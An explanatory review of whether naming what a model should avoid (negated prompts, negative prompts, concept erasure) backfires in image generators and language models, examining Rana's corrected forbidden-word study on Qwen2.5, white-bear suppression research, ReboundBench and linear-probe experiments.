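# How reliable is it to steer an AI model away from something by naming it?

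## Three ways to name what a model should avoid, and how they can fail

People who use a generative model, a program that produces text or images on request, often want to keep something out of the result, and they usually name it. A user might ask an image generator for "a desk without a lamp", or a company might instruct its chat assistant not to discuss competitors. Engineers can also alter a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. All three methods require someone to specify the unwanted thing, and people have long suspected that this can backfire, so that the word "lamp" causes a lamp to appear.

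Companies that sell image generators give different advice on how to keep something out of a picture. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* warns that the word "people" in the request "a rainy city street at night with no people" may cause the model to include them, and recommends moving the word to a separate input field for unwanted things. Black Forest Labs offers no such field for its FLUX image models. Its *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* tells users to replace "no people" with "empty street, deserted scene". For the later FLUX 3 Image, the company suggests that if an unwanted object keeps appearing, users should describe early and in detail what should replace it.

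### How a language model chooses words

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Experimenters sometimes always take the most probable token instead, which makes a run repeatable.

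A language model responds to a prompt by continuing the text. It answers questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, and because developers then train it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. It processes prohibitions in the same way. If the prompt is "Describe a desk. Do not mention a lamp", the probability of each later token depends partly on both "not" and "lamp". Training on instructions should make "lamp" less likely to appear in the response, but a word that has just occurred in a text is often likely to occur again, which makes "lamp" more likely. The mechanism alone does not determine which effect is larger.

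### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the image generators that matter here are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea as a pair of processes: one gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns to run the other way. In the usual recipe, which *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) sets out, training begins with a clean image *x*₀ and mixes in random noise *ε*:

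*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

Here *t* is the step number. As *t* grows, *a*ₜ shrinks, so *x*ₜ contains less of the image and more noise. A neural network takes the noisy image *x*ₜ and estimates the noise in it. Solving the equation for *x*₀ with that estimate gives a guess at the clean image. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. The picture's rough structure appears first and its detail later.

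A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the prompt into a list of numbers for each token. The image network uses these lists at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on some tokens more than others. As *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes, modern systems commonly work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. Both "a desk without a lamp" and "a desk with a lamp" supply the image network with numbers for "lamp", so the difference between the two requests depends entirely on how the encoder processes "without".

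### Where the exclusion can go

The lamp is the target concept, the thing the model is supposed to avoid. A target concept could also be an artistic style, a topic, a piece of knowledge or a kind of behaviour. The exclusion can go in three places.

The easiest place to name what a model should avoid is the text of the request, since the user only has to type it. "A desk without a lamp" is a negated prompt, and so is an instruction to a chat assistant not to say "Paris".

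A user can also exclude something through the sampling procedure, the step-by-step removal of noise. They enter "a desk" as the prompt and "lamp", not "no lamp", as a negative prompt in a separate field. At each step, the program compares the network's predictions under different descriptions and steers the picture towards the desk and away from the lamp. This technique is called guidance.

The remaining place is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. In concept erasure, engineers change the weights so that even the prompt "a desk with a lamp" produces a desk and no lamp. When the target is knowledge in a language model, this is usually called unlearning. It requires access to the weights, which users of most commercial systems lack, but the engineers only have to name the target once, while editing. After that, a user who wants a plain desk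 can just ask for a desk.

### Four outcomes besides success

An exclusion succeeds if the lamp is gone and the rest of the picture is as good as it would have been without the exclusion. The most obvious failure is under-suppression, where the lamp still appears every time or too often. Priming is a stronger claim, that naming the lamp made it more likely to appear than if the user hadn't mentioned it.

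With a bypass, the exclusion works for ordinary requests but fails for others. An erased model might fail to draw "a lamp" but still draw one when asked for "a brass stand with a green glass shade, glowing", or it might start drawing lamps again after someone trains it further on unrelated pictures. Researchers look for remaining traces of the concept with probes, which are tests that do not depend on asking for it by name. One probe gives the model a half-finished picture of a lamp to complete. Another is a small classifier that tries to detect the concept in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a picture.

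Collateral damage is harm to anything other than what was named. For example, the lamp disappears but the desk is blurred, or the model can no longer draw candles and windows either.

One exclusion can show several of these at once, and priming is the one that people most easily claim on the wrong evidence. Suppose somebody makes 100 images from each of three prompts, with two different models, and counts the lamps. The numbers are invented:

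| Prompt | Model A: images with a lamp | Model B: images with a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| "a desk with a lamp" | 90 | 90 |
| "a desk without a lamp" | 30 | 30 |
| "a desk" | 10 | 50 |

The top row is the positive counterpart, the same request with the target concept asked for. The bottom row is the omission baseline, the same request with the target concept left out. In model A, a user who doesn't mention lamps gets 10 of them and a user who forbids them gets 30, so the prohibition triples the rate, which is priming. Model B puts a lamp on half its desks unasked, and the same prohibition cuts the rate from 50 to 30. Both models under-suppress, because 30 is still far too many when the user has forbidden lamps. The upper two rows are identical for the two models, so only a comparison with the omission baseline shows that "without a lamp" produces more lamps in model A.

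Real studies do use only the upper two rows. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, scores each model by how often the target appears under positive prompts minus how often it appears under negated ones. Where possible, it pairs images by seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so that only the prompts differ. A score near 1 means that the model draws the thing on request and leaves it out when told to. On the invented figures, both models score 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A score below zero would mean that "without a lamp" produces more lamps than "with a lamp", which is a different matter from priming. Priming can occur even when the score is well above zero. The score is a good measure of whether a model distinguishes the two requests, but it cannot show priming by itself.

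An omission baseline has difficulties too. The gap has to be larger than luck would produce. 30 lamps against 10 in a hundred images is convincing, but the same ratio in only ten images could easily be luck. The prompt "a desk without a lamp" is also longer than "a desk" and contains a negation, so a further control such as "a desk without a plant" helps to separate the effect of the word "lamp" from the effect of forbidding anything at all.

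In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) made both comparisons. They tested prompts that mention a concept, forbid it or leave it out, and for part of the study they added prompts that forbid something unrelated. Their classifiers detected a forbidden concept in the model's activations more readily than one the prompt left out. This does not show priming in the sense used here, which concerns what the model produces. For this analysis they also discarded every response in which the model used the forbidden concept outright, so the result cannot be used to determine how often a prohibition fails or whether it makes failure more likely.

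### The white bear

The priming hypothesis comes from the psychology of thought suppression. In an old story, the young Dostoevsky perplexed his brother by challenging him not to think of a white bear. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues turned this challenge into an experiment in their 1987 paper, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. Thirty-four students each sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder for five-minute periods. Half first tried not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of it, and then tried to think of it. The other half did the tasks in reverse order.

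None of the students suppressed the thought completely. Those who began by suppressing it rang the bell or mentioned the bear about 6.3 times in five minutes. The better-known result is that when these students were later free to think of the bear, they averaged 22.1 rings or mentions, compared with 16.4 among students who had started by thinking of it. Psychologists call this the rebound effect. In a second experiment, some participants were told to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. They still thought of the bear during suppression, but their rebound was significantly smaller.

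The experiment has groups matching the top two rows of the invented table, but none matching the bottom row. The comparison group was told to think of the bear, and no group talked for five minutes without having heard about bears. During the suppression period, the instruction seems to have partly worked, since 6.3 is far below 16.4. The rebound came after the ban had ended, whereas a user who asks for a desk without a lamp never lifts the ban.

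Wegner's later explanation, ironic process theory (*Ironic processes of mental control*, 1994), proposes that two processes together keep a thought away. An operating process searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process checks for the unwanted thought with little effort and without awareness, but it has to stay sensitive to that thought to do so. The operating process prevails as long as the person has attention to spare. Stress, time pressure or a competing task weakens it while the monitoring continues, so the unwanted thought becomes more frequent. The theory therefore predicts an ironic increase in the thought during suppression only under mental load, and a rebound afterwards with or without load.

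Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested these predictions by pooling 31 studies and comparing people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. Without mental load, the suppressors thought of the target less than the concentrators did, by 1.38 standard deviations. Under load, such as memorising a string of digits, they thought of it more, by 0.34. The rebound was small, at 0.19, and no longer differed significantly from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out comparisons with people who could think about whatever they liked, so the bottom row of the table is missing here too. They also point out that load makes the concentrators think of the target less, which may account for part of the 0.34.

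Other psychologists are even more sceptical. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, observes that the field accepts the ironic increase as fact although the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on experimental artefacts. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that the rebound was reversed in 46% of the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed. Niczyporuk also contrasts the white-bear studies with experiments in which people learn pairs of words. When they then see the first word of a pair, they either recall its partner or keep it out of mind. Later they remember the suppressed partners worse than words from pairs that did not come up in between. That comparison is closer to an omission baseline than anything in the white-bear studies, and it favours suppression.

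Researchers have nonetheless applied the white bear idea to AI models. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) claims to be the first discussion of the phenomenon in large models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) looks for a rebound in language models but leaves open whether any likeness to people is genuine or superficial. The human results are only an analogy and aren't evidence about models. Ironic process theory concerns what happens when a person's mental effort runs short. A diffusion model has no obvious counterpart to this, since it runs the same network over the picture at each step whether or not the prompt contains a prohibition.

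## Forbidding a single word in Qwen2.5

A ban on one word is the easiest exclusion to check, because a program only has to look for the word in the answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested 2,500 such bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model with about 7 billion weights that Alibaba released for anyone to download (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Rana also measured how likely the model was to use each word when the prompt did not mention it, so the study has an omission baseline.

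In the first version of the study, Rana concluded that most failures happen because naming a word primes the model to say it. Rana later found errors in the code, corrected them and reran every experiment for the second version. In the new results, the model still often says the forbidden word, but priming no longer explains most of the failures.

### Measuring how likely the word was beforehand

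Each prompt has a blank or a question that calls for one word. Some are idioms, such as "Spill the ___", where the target word is "beans". Others ask for facts, such as the capital of France, or common knowledge, such as what scissors do to paper. The rest are creative or surreal sentences in which the missing word is harder to guess. A language model wrote many of the prompts. When several good prompts existed for the same word, Rana kept one at random rather than the one where the word was most likely, to avoid selecting prompts by the quantity under study.

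The model received every prompt in two forms. One began with "Answer with one word", followed by the question. The other added a ban such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer." Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt that included the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared.

The central measure is *P*₀, the probability that the model answers with the target word when there is no ban. Rana calls it semantic pressure. Computing it requires no sampling. The program feeds the model the question followed by the word and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. The program multiplies this by the probability that the word ends there, so that "bookshop" does not count as "book", and adds up the results for different spellings:

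*P*₀ = Σ *P*(spelling) · *P*(the word ends there)

*P*₁ is the same quantity with the ban in the prompt. The suppression, *P*₀ − *P*₁, is how much the ban lowers the word's probability. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the suppression is 0.60, or 60 percentage points. A negative value means the word is more likely with the ban than without it, which is called priming.

### How often the model used the forbidden word

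Rana grouped the prompts into five bins by *P*₀. The rerun gave these violation rates:

| Probability without the ban (*P*₀) | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

The model failed most often when the word was the obvious answer, but even then the ban made the word less common. In every bin from 0.2 upwards, the violation rate was lower than the lowest *P*₀ in the bin. For instance, words that the model would have used 60 to 80% of the time appeared in 22% of answers. In the lowest bin, where *P*₀ ranges from 0 to 20%, the violation rate was 5.4%, so we can't tell whether the ban made the word rarer or more common.

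In the first version, Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

*p*(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −2.40 + 2.27 · *P*₀

For a *P*₀ of 0.1, *z* is −2.17 and the predicted violation rate is 10%, the same as without the ban. For a *P*₀ of 0.9, *z* is −0.36 and the predicted rate is 41%. The observed rates in the lowest and highest bins were 9% and 46% in the first version and 5% and 44% in the rerun, which suggests a somewhat steeper curve than these coefficients give. In the rerun, the rate also barely changes between 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubles, which a smooth curve doesn't capture.

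### The average effect of the ban

Rana divides the prompts into successes, where the model avoided the word, and failures, where it did not. Among the prompts with the highest *P*₀, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in 465 successes and by 0.19 in 438 failures. In the first version, Rana presented a similar contrast across all prompts, 0.228 for successes and 0.052 for failures, as a central finding about the mechanism.

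The contrast follows largely from how the groups are defined. If a word had a *P*₀ of 0.95 and the model still used it, *P*₁ was probably high too, which makes the difference between them small. Sorting prompts by outcome therefore separates large from small suppression almost automatically, and it cannot show why the ban worked better on some prompts than on others.

Combining the two groups removes this problem. Weighting each group's average by its number of prompts gives the ban's overall effect in the bin. This is a calculation from Rana's rounded figures:

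(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56

The ban cut the probability of these likely words by about 56 percentage points. Because *P*₀ is at most 1, the remaining probability was at most about 44%, which is close to the share of sampled answers in which the model used the word.

In the lowest bin, the suppression averaged 0.02 in 942 successes and −0.41 in 62 failures:

(942 × 0.02 + 62 × (−0.41)) / 1,004 ≈ −0.007

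For prompts where the model was already very unlikely to use the word, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.7 percentage points on average. Because the group averages are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The ban could do almost nothing useful for these prompts because the word had little probability to lose.

Priming was much stronger in a small group of prompts than the average suggests. In 62 of the 1,004 prompts, or 6%, the model used a word that had been unlikely until the ban named it, and the word's probability rose by 41 points on average. These prompts are again selected by outcome, so some rise is expected, because an unlikely word can hardly become the answer unless its probability rises. Still, the rises are large, and they are measured against the omission baseline. The ban may work as a hint. In an example from the first version, the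 model completed "By the ___" with "book" although the prompt forbade that word. Many words can follow "By the", and the ban supplied one of them. A control that forbade an unrelated word would help to test this.

### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running state, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from that state after the last layer. Rana examined this process with three methods.

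The logit lens converts the running state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the first version, the target word stayed below 0.01% up to layer 20 and then rose steeply between layers 21 and 27, with or without the ban. One of the errors Rana later corrected distorted the values at the last layer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026) that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which later layers may overwrite or ignore. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Rana's measurements inside the model also cover only the first token of the target word, so they do not match *P*₁ for words of more than one token.

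Attribution splits the word's final score into the amounts that individual parts of the network contributed. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model turns into probabilities. For likely words under a ban, the rerun gives the following contributions at layer 27:

| | Attention | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Failures (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 |

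Attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward network raised it. In failures, where the model used the word, the feed-forward network raised the score more and attention lowered it less. The first version reported that attention lowered the score more in failures, but the corrected figures show the opposite. Grouping by outcome also limits this comparison. The word needed a high score for the model to use it, so some part of the model had to raise the score in failures.

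Activation patching changes a model's computation by saving its internal activations on one prompt, then using them to overwrite some of its activations on a similar prompt (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the output changes, the overwritten part carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Rana ran the model with the ban and, one layer at a time, replaced the running state with the state from the run without the ban.

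Patching any layer from 0 to 17 changed the target word's probability by less than one percentage point. The effects grew from about layer 18. At layers 26 and 27, patching raised the probability by 24 to 38 points in successes, undoing much of the ban's effect. In failures, the same patch lowered the probability by 11 to 14 points, so on average the word had been less likely in the run without the ban. This drop may be due to how the experiment sampled its 250 prompts. It took equal numbers from the five bins, which gave failures with a low *P*₀, where priming is most likely, more weight than they have among all 2,500 prompts.

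The patching results suggest that the ban starts to affect the choice of answer after about layer 18, but they do not identify the layers where a failure begins. In the first version, Rana took them as proof that layers 23 to 27 cause the failures. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch at a late layer also carries over everything that earlier layers computed. At layer 27 the running state is almost the finished answer, so patching it mostly replaces one answer with the other.

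### The priming figure and its correction

The first version attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming and the other 63 to what Rana called override. In override, the ban lowered the word's probability, but the late feed-forward networks outweighed this effect. Rana concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk and advised against it.

A failure counted as priming if the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not", or if the ban raised the word's probability. Only the second condition measures priming, since the first is a guess about the cause. Because either condition was enough, the first accounted for most of the 87.5%.

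Rana had not checked how often the successes met the same conditions. The rerun did:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" | 90% | 93% |
| Ban raised the word's probability | 27% | 13% |

The attention pattern appears in nine in ten failures, but it is slightly more common when the model obeys, so it cannot explain why the model disobeys. This is unsurprising in hindsight, since a model has to take in which word is forbidden to avoid it. Without the base rate, a normal part of reading the instruction had looked like a sign of failure. The first version already contained some evidence of this. Among likely words, the forbidden word received a 0.205 share of the model's attention to the instruction in failures and 0.200 in successes.

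The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Some difference is inevitable, because a word is more likely to appear when its probability has risen. But in the other 73% of failures, the ban did not raise the word's probability at all, so most of what the first version called priming was under-suppression.

Rana also corrected several other errors. The logit lens code had applied a normalisation step twice at the last layer, and the patching experiment had reused a saved state that earlier patches had altered. The prompts had lacked the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, so they were not in the form the model was trained on. The confidence intervals had treated the 16 answers to each prompt as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Rana had also stated that every prompt had a *P*₀ of at least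 0.2, although 1,193 of the 2,500 did not.

The definition of *P*₀ changed as well. The first version counted "Paris" and "Paris." as separate answers and added their probabilities, although the probability of "Paris" already includes the cases where a full stop follows. The total could therefore exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In one of its examples, about the currency of Brazil, the suppression is 0.92 and the remaining probability is 0.82. If both figures describe the same quantity, the word started at 1.74.

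### Whether other models behave the same way

Rana tested one model of moderate size on a task that users rarely set. A model asked to name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris" has no good answer, so some violations may come from a conflict between answering correctly and obeying the ban. Because the answers were one word long, the test also could not measure whether a forbidden word returns later in a longer text.

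Newer and larger models make a similar mistake on a related task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city but Madrid would answer. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally, much as violations rise with *P*₀ in Rana's data.

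Yoon and colleagues also have better evidence that suppression was too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, they identified neurons whose activity changes when a question contains "not", and found weaker versions of the same changes when the model failed. When they doubled these changes in cases where the model had repeated its answer, repetition fell from 100% to 59%. They then trained the model to correct itself more strongly when it was more confident. On types of question absent from this training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%.

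The role of the late layers is less clear. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave open models, including Qwen2.5, sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". The right answer scored higher than a wrong one in only 45 to 58% of cases, compared with 92 to 97% when "not" was removed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention in the later layers promoting the wrong answer, and switching it off from the best-performing layer onwards raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to 65%. In Rana's experiment, by contrast, late attention worked against the forbidden word. The tasks differ, since Rana's prompts name the exact word to avoid, while Zhou and colleagues' sentences exclude a category and leave the model to work out which words belong to it.

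Word games give the model more room to obey. In Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, played 194 Italian cards with two open models, and compared prompts that listed the forbidden words with prompts that did not mention them. The figures show how many descriptions contained at least one forbidden word exactly as written on the card:

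| Model | Forbidden words not mentioned | Forbidden words listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 46% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 55% | 16% |

Naming the words helped a great deal in all three cases. The descriptions had up to 30 words, so the models had room to express the same idea in other words. Reasoning before answering also helped, but those runs used a setting that discourages repetition, which may account for part of the difference. The restrictions also made the answers harder to guess from the descriptions. When Gemma 3 4B guessed from its own descriptions, its ten best guesses included the right word for 25% of the unrestricted descriptions and 11% of the restricted ones.

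### Forbidding a word without naming it

Rana's first version suggested alternatives to naming the word, such as forbidding all cities instead of "Paris" or asking for "general geographic terms", but Rana tested none of them. The main argument for them was the 87.5% figure, and that argument is much weaker after the rerun. For likely words, the named ban lowered the probability by 56 points, so a better alternative would have to lower it by more. For unlikely words, a user has good reason not to mention the word at all, since the ban has almost no benefit and occasionally makes the model produce the word.

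Other studies give little reason to expect that avoiding the name solves the problem. The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" never mentions Madrid, and models still answer "Madrid". In the nearest direct comparison, Ramnauth and Scassellati report that the target appeared in 10% of responses when the prompt didn't mention it and in none when the prompt forbade it, whether by name or by description. Because they discarded some responses, the zeros may overstate how well the bans worked.

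Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the words in Gemma 3 4B without putting them in the prompt. They found the internal feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word and pushed the model's activations away from that feature as it wrote. The model still used a forbidden word in 31% of descriptions, compared with 2.6% under an ordinary ban in the prompt, and many of the descriptions drifted into English, French or Spanish.

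Developers who control the sampling program can block a word by setting the probability of its tokens to zero. In the Taboo experiments, this removed every exact use of a forbidden word from Gemma 3 4B's descriptions, but a crude block can block many other tokens too. When one card forbade "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", the program blocked 2,171 tokens. Candussio and colleagues avoided this with a second method that lets the model finish each word and goes back only if the word is on the forbidden list.

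## Forbidding a topic across a longer text

A program can easily check an answer for one forbidden word, but a topic can come up in other words or several sentences later. An assistant told not to mention knives might describe a kitchen without using the word and still write mostly about chopping. Two studies tested bans of this kind for a white bear effect, with conflicting results. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues conclude that telling a language model not to mention a word makes the word more likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept stays detectable inside the model, but usually less clearly than a concept the prompt asks for.

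### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues generated about 5,000 prompts from templates and released them as ReboundBench. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids a related word and continues with distracting text. One example combines a request to write about farm animals, the ban "Do not mention sheep" and the sentence "Cows and pigs are often raised for food." The distractors are up to 1,024 tokens long and are of three kinds: semantic (text on the topic that avoids the word), syntactic (grammatical filler with little content) and repetition (restatements of the surrounding text). They stand in for the mental load in the human experiments. The researchers measure only the probability that the forbidden word comes next and do not have the models write an answer.

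For the headline measure, Mann and colleagues rank the distractors by length within each model, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and call this rank the load, ℓ. They then compute

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ *P*(word | ban, load ℓ) − average log₂ *P*(word | ban, load of at least 0.95)

The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the word's probability, so a value of 6 means the word is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as it is after the longest distractors. Mann and colleagues call every positive value rebound. They assume that the longest distractors weaken the ban until the model gives the word its natural probability.

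That assumption is doubtful, because the distractors dilute the topic along with the ban. "Sheep" is fairly likely just after a request to write about farm animals, whether or not the prompt forbids it, and less likely after a thousand tokens of filler. Semantic distractors add another problem, because a long passage about farms that never mentions sheep is evidence that the next word won't be "sheep". The baseline could therefore be well below the probability the word would have had without a ban.

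A second measure, the suppression score, avoids this. It compares prompts that contain the ban with matching prompts that leave it out, at the same distractor length *L*:

*S*(*L*) = average of [log *P*(word | no ban, *L*) − log *P*(word | ban, *L*)]

A negative score indicates priming. The two measures can point in opposite directions, as these invented probabilities show:

| | No distractor | Longest distractor |
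|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| Without the ban | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |

The headline measure gives a rebound of 6 bits, because 1/16 is 64 times 1/1,024. But the ban halved the word's probability, so the suppression score is +1 bit.

Mann and colleagues define the suppression score but report no values for it in their results or appendix. The abstract of the later conference version repeats the claim of rebound, again without a score. The published rebound figures therefore do not show priming.

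They do show how the word's probability falls as text accumulates after the ban. Semantic distractors generally gave the largest values and repetition the smallest. In nearly every combination of model and distractor, the difference fell to half its peak by a load between 0.04 and 0.23. Because distractor lengths increase in powers of two, these loads correspond to distractors much shorter than 1,024 tokens. So the forbidden word is most likely soon after the prompt names it. A general tendency to repeat recent words would produce the same pattern. The measure can't show whether a ban wears off over a long text, because it is close to zero by definition for the longest distractors.

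The choice of models also limits the result. Five of the nine (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, BLOOM-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) date from 2019 to 2023, and their developers trained them to continue text, not to follow instructions. Such models process "Do not mention sheep" mainly as text that contains the word "sheep". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest and largest models, was the exception. Its rebound values were minimal or negative, on average 10.7 bits below those of BLOOM-560M. It also did well in the Taboo experiment, especially when it reasoned first. Mann and colleagues suggest that its architecture or its synthetic training data may be responsible. Its recency alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-14B also came out in 2025 and did show rebound.

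Mann and colleagues also looked for the cause of rebound inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They switched off the model's attention heads, units that work in parallel within each layer, one at a time. Of the roughly one thousand heads, 26.7% contributed to rebound, 29.7% contributed to suppression, and the rest made little difference. Typically 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. They report no such test on prompts without a ban, so the heads that make the forbidden word more likely may simply do the same for any word that has just occurred.

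A further experiment measured how sharply each model distinguishes a neutral statement about a concept from a negative one. Models that drew a sharper distinction tended to have longer-lasting rebound, but the correlation was only about 0.44, which could easily be chance with nine models.

### Detecting a forbidden concept with a linear probe

Ramnauth and Scassellati do report results for prompts that never mention the concept. Their 17 concept categories include weapons, self-harm, privacy and copyrighted material, besides the white bear itself. They wrote 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in five versions:

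| Version | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description" |
| Forbidden by name | "Do not mention white bear" |
| Forbidden by description | A ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers" |

To look for the concept inside the model, they used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

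*f*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training finds the weights *w* that best separate two sets of examples. For the white bear, one set has sentences about a bear crossing a frozen landscape, and the other has similar sentences about seals or snow. Each concept has only about 58 examples, and Ramnauth and Scassellati held back 35% of them for testing. The probes classified roughly 80% of the held-back examples correctly.

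When the probes read the tokens associated with the concept, the average score at layer 16 was 0.90 if the prompt asked for the concept, 0.83 if it forbade it and 0.26 if it left it out. The order was the same at most layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati define the strongest form of the white bear effect as a forbidden concept scoring higher than a requested one, and they conclude that their results do not consistently support this. Priming only requires a forbidden concept to score higher than one that isn't mentioned. By that looser standard the internal effect is large, although a higher probe score does not mean that the concept is more likely to appear in the answer.

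One result does look like the strict version. When the probes read only the last token, the forbidden concept scored 0.67 at layer 3, against 0.37 for the requested concept and 0.39 for the absent one. But the requested concept should not score lower than the absent one, so the probe was probably picking up something else. The wording of the prompts may explain it. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with a different word, and early layers mostly carry information about the current token and its neighbours.

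A similar objection applies to the main result. Of the two prompts, only the one that forbids the bear contains the words "white bear". A probe that recognises text about white bears should give that prompt a high score even if the model is about to follow the instruction perfectly. A high score is almost guaranteed when the probe reads the tokens "white bear" themselves.

Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated this, which is why they included bans that describe the concept without naming it. They tried these on two more models as well, averaging the activations over all tokens:

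| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

This rules out the crudest explanation, that the probes only match a particular word. The probes could still be detecting the subject of the prompt, because a description of a polar bear is still about a polar bear. A better test would read the activations only while the model writes its answer.

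### Attention to the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a ban drew slightly less of the model's attention to the concept than a request did, though they had expected it to draw more. On average, the tokens for the concept received about 1.0% of attention under a ban and 1.2% under a request. To see whether any effect was specific to the concept, they also compared the ban with an unrelated ban. The shares were 1.04% and 0.95% (p = .55), and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. This comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, so it is weak evidence either way.

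Individual heads differed more. One head in layer 14 gave the concept 6.8 percentage points more attention under a ban than under a request, and 5.3 points more than under an unrelated ban. The second difference has a p-value of .0057, but with about a thousand heads to choose from, five or six would reach that level by chance. Even a real difference would be weak evidence of failure, since in Rana's experiment Qwen2.5 attended to the forbidden word at least as often when it followed the ban as when it broke it.

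### Leakage without the forbidden word

A forbidden concept can influence a text that never names it. To test for this, Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar in meaning each response was to the concept. They call a rise in similarity semantic leakage.

| Version | Average similarity | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 408 |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 408 |
| Forbidden by name | 0.284 | 375 |
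| Forbidden by description | 0.282 | 380 |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 408 |

In matched pairs, banning a concept by name raised similarity by 0.012 compared with leaving the concept out. The rise is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), but it is only a tenth of the 0.120 rise from requesting the concept. For example, when the prompt forbade self-harm as a topic, responses often turned to crisis management and psychiatric care.

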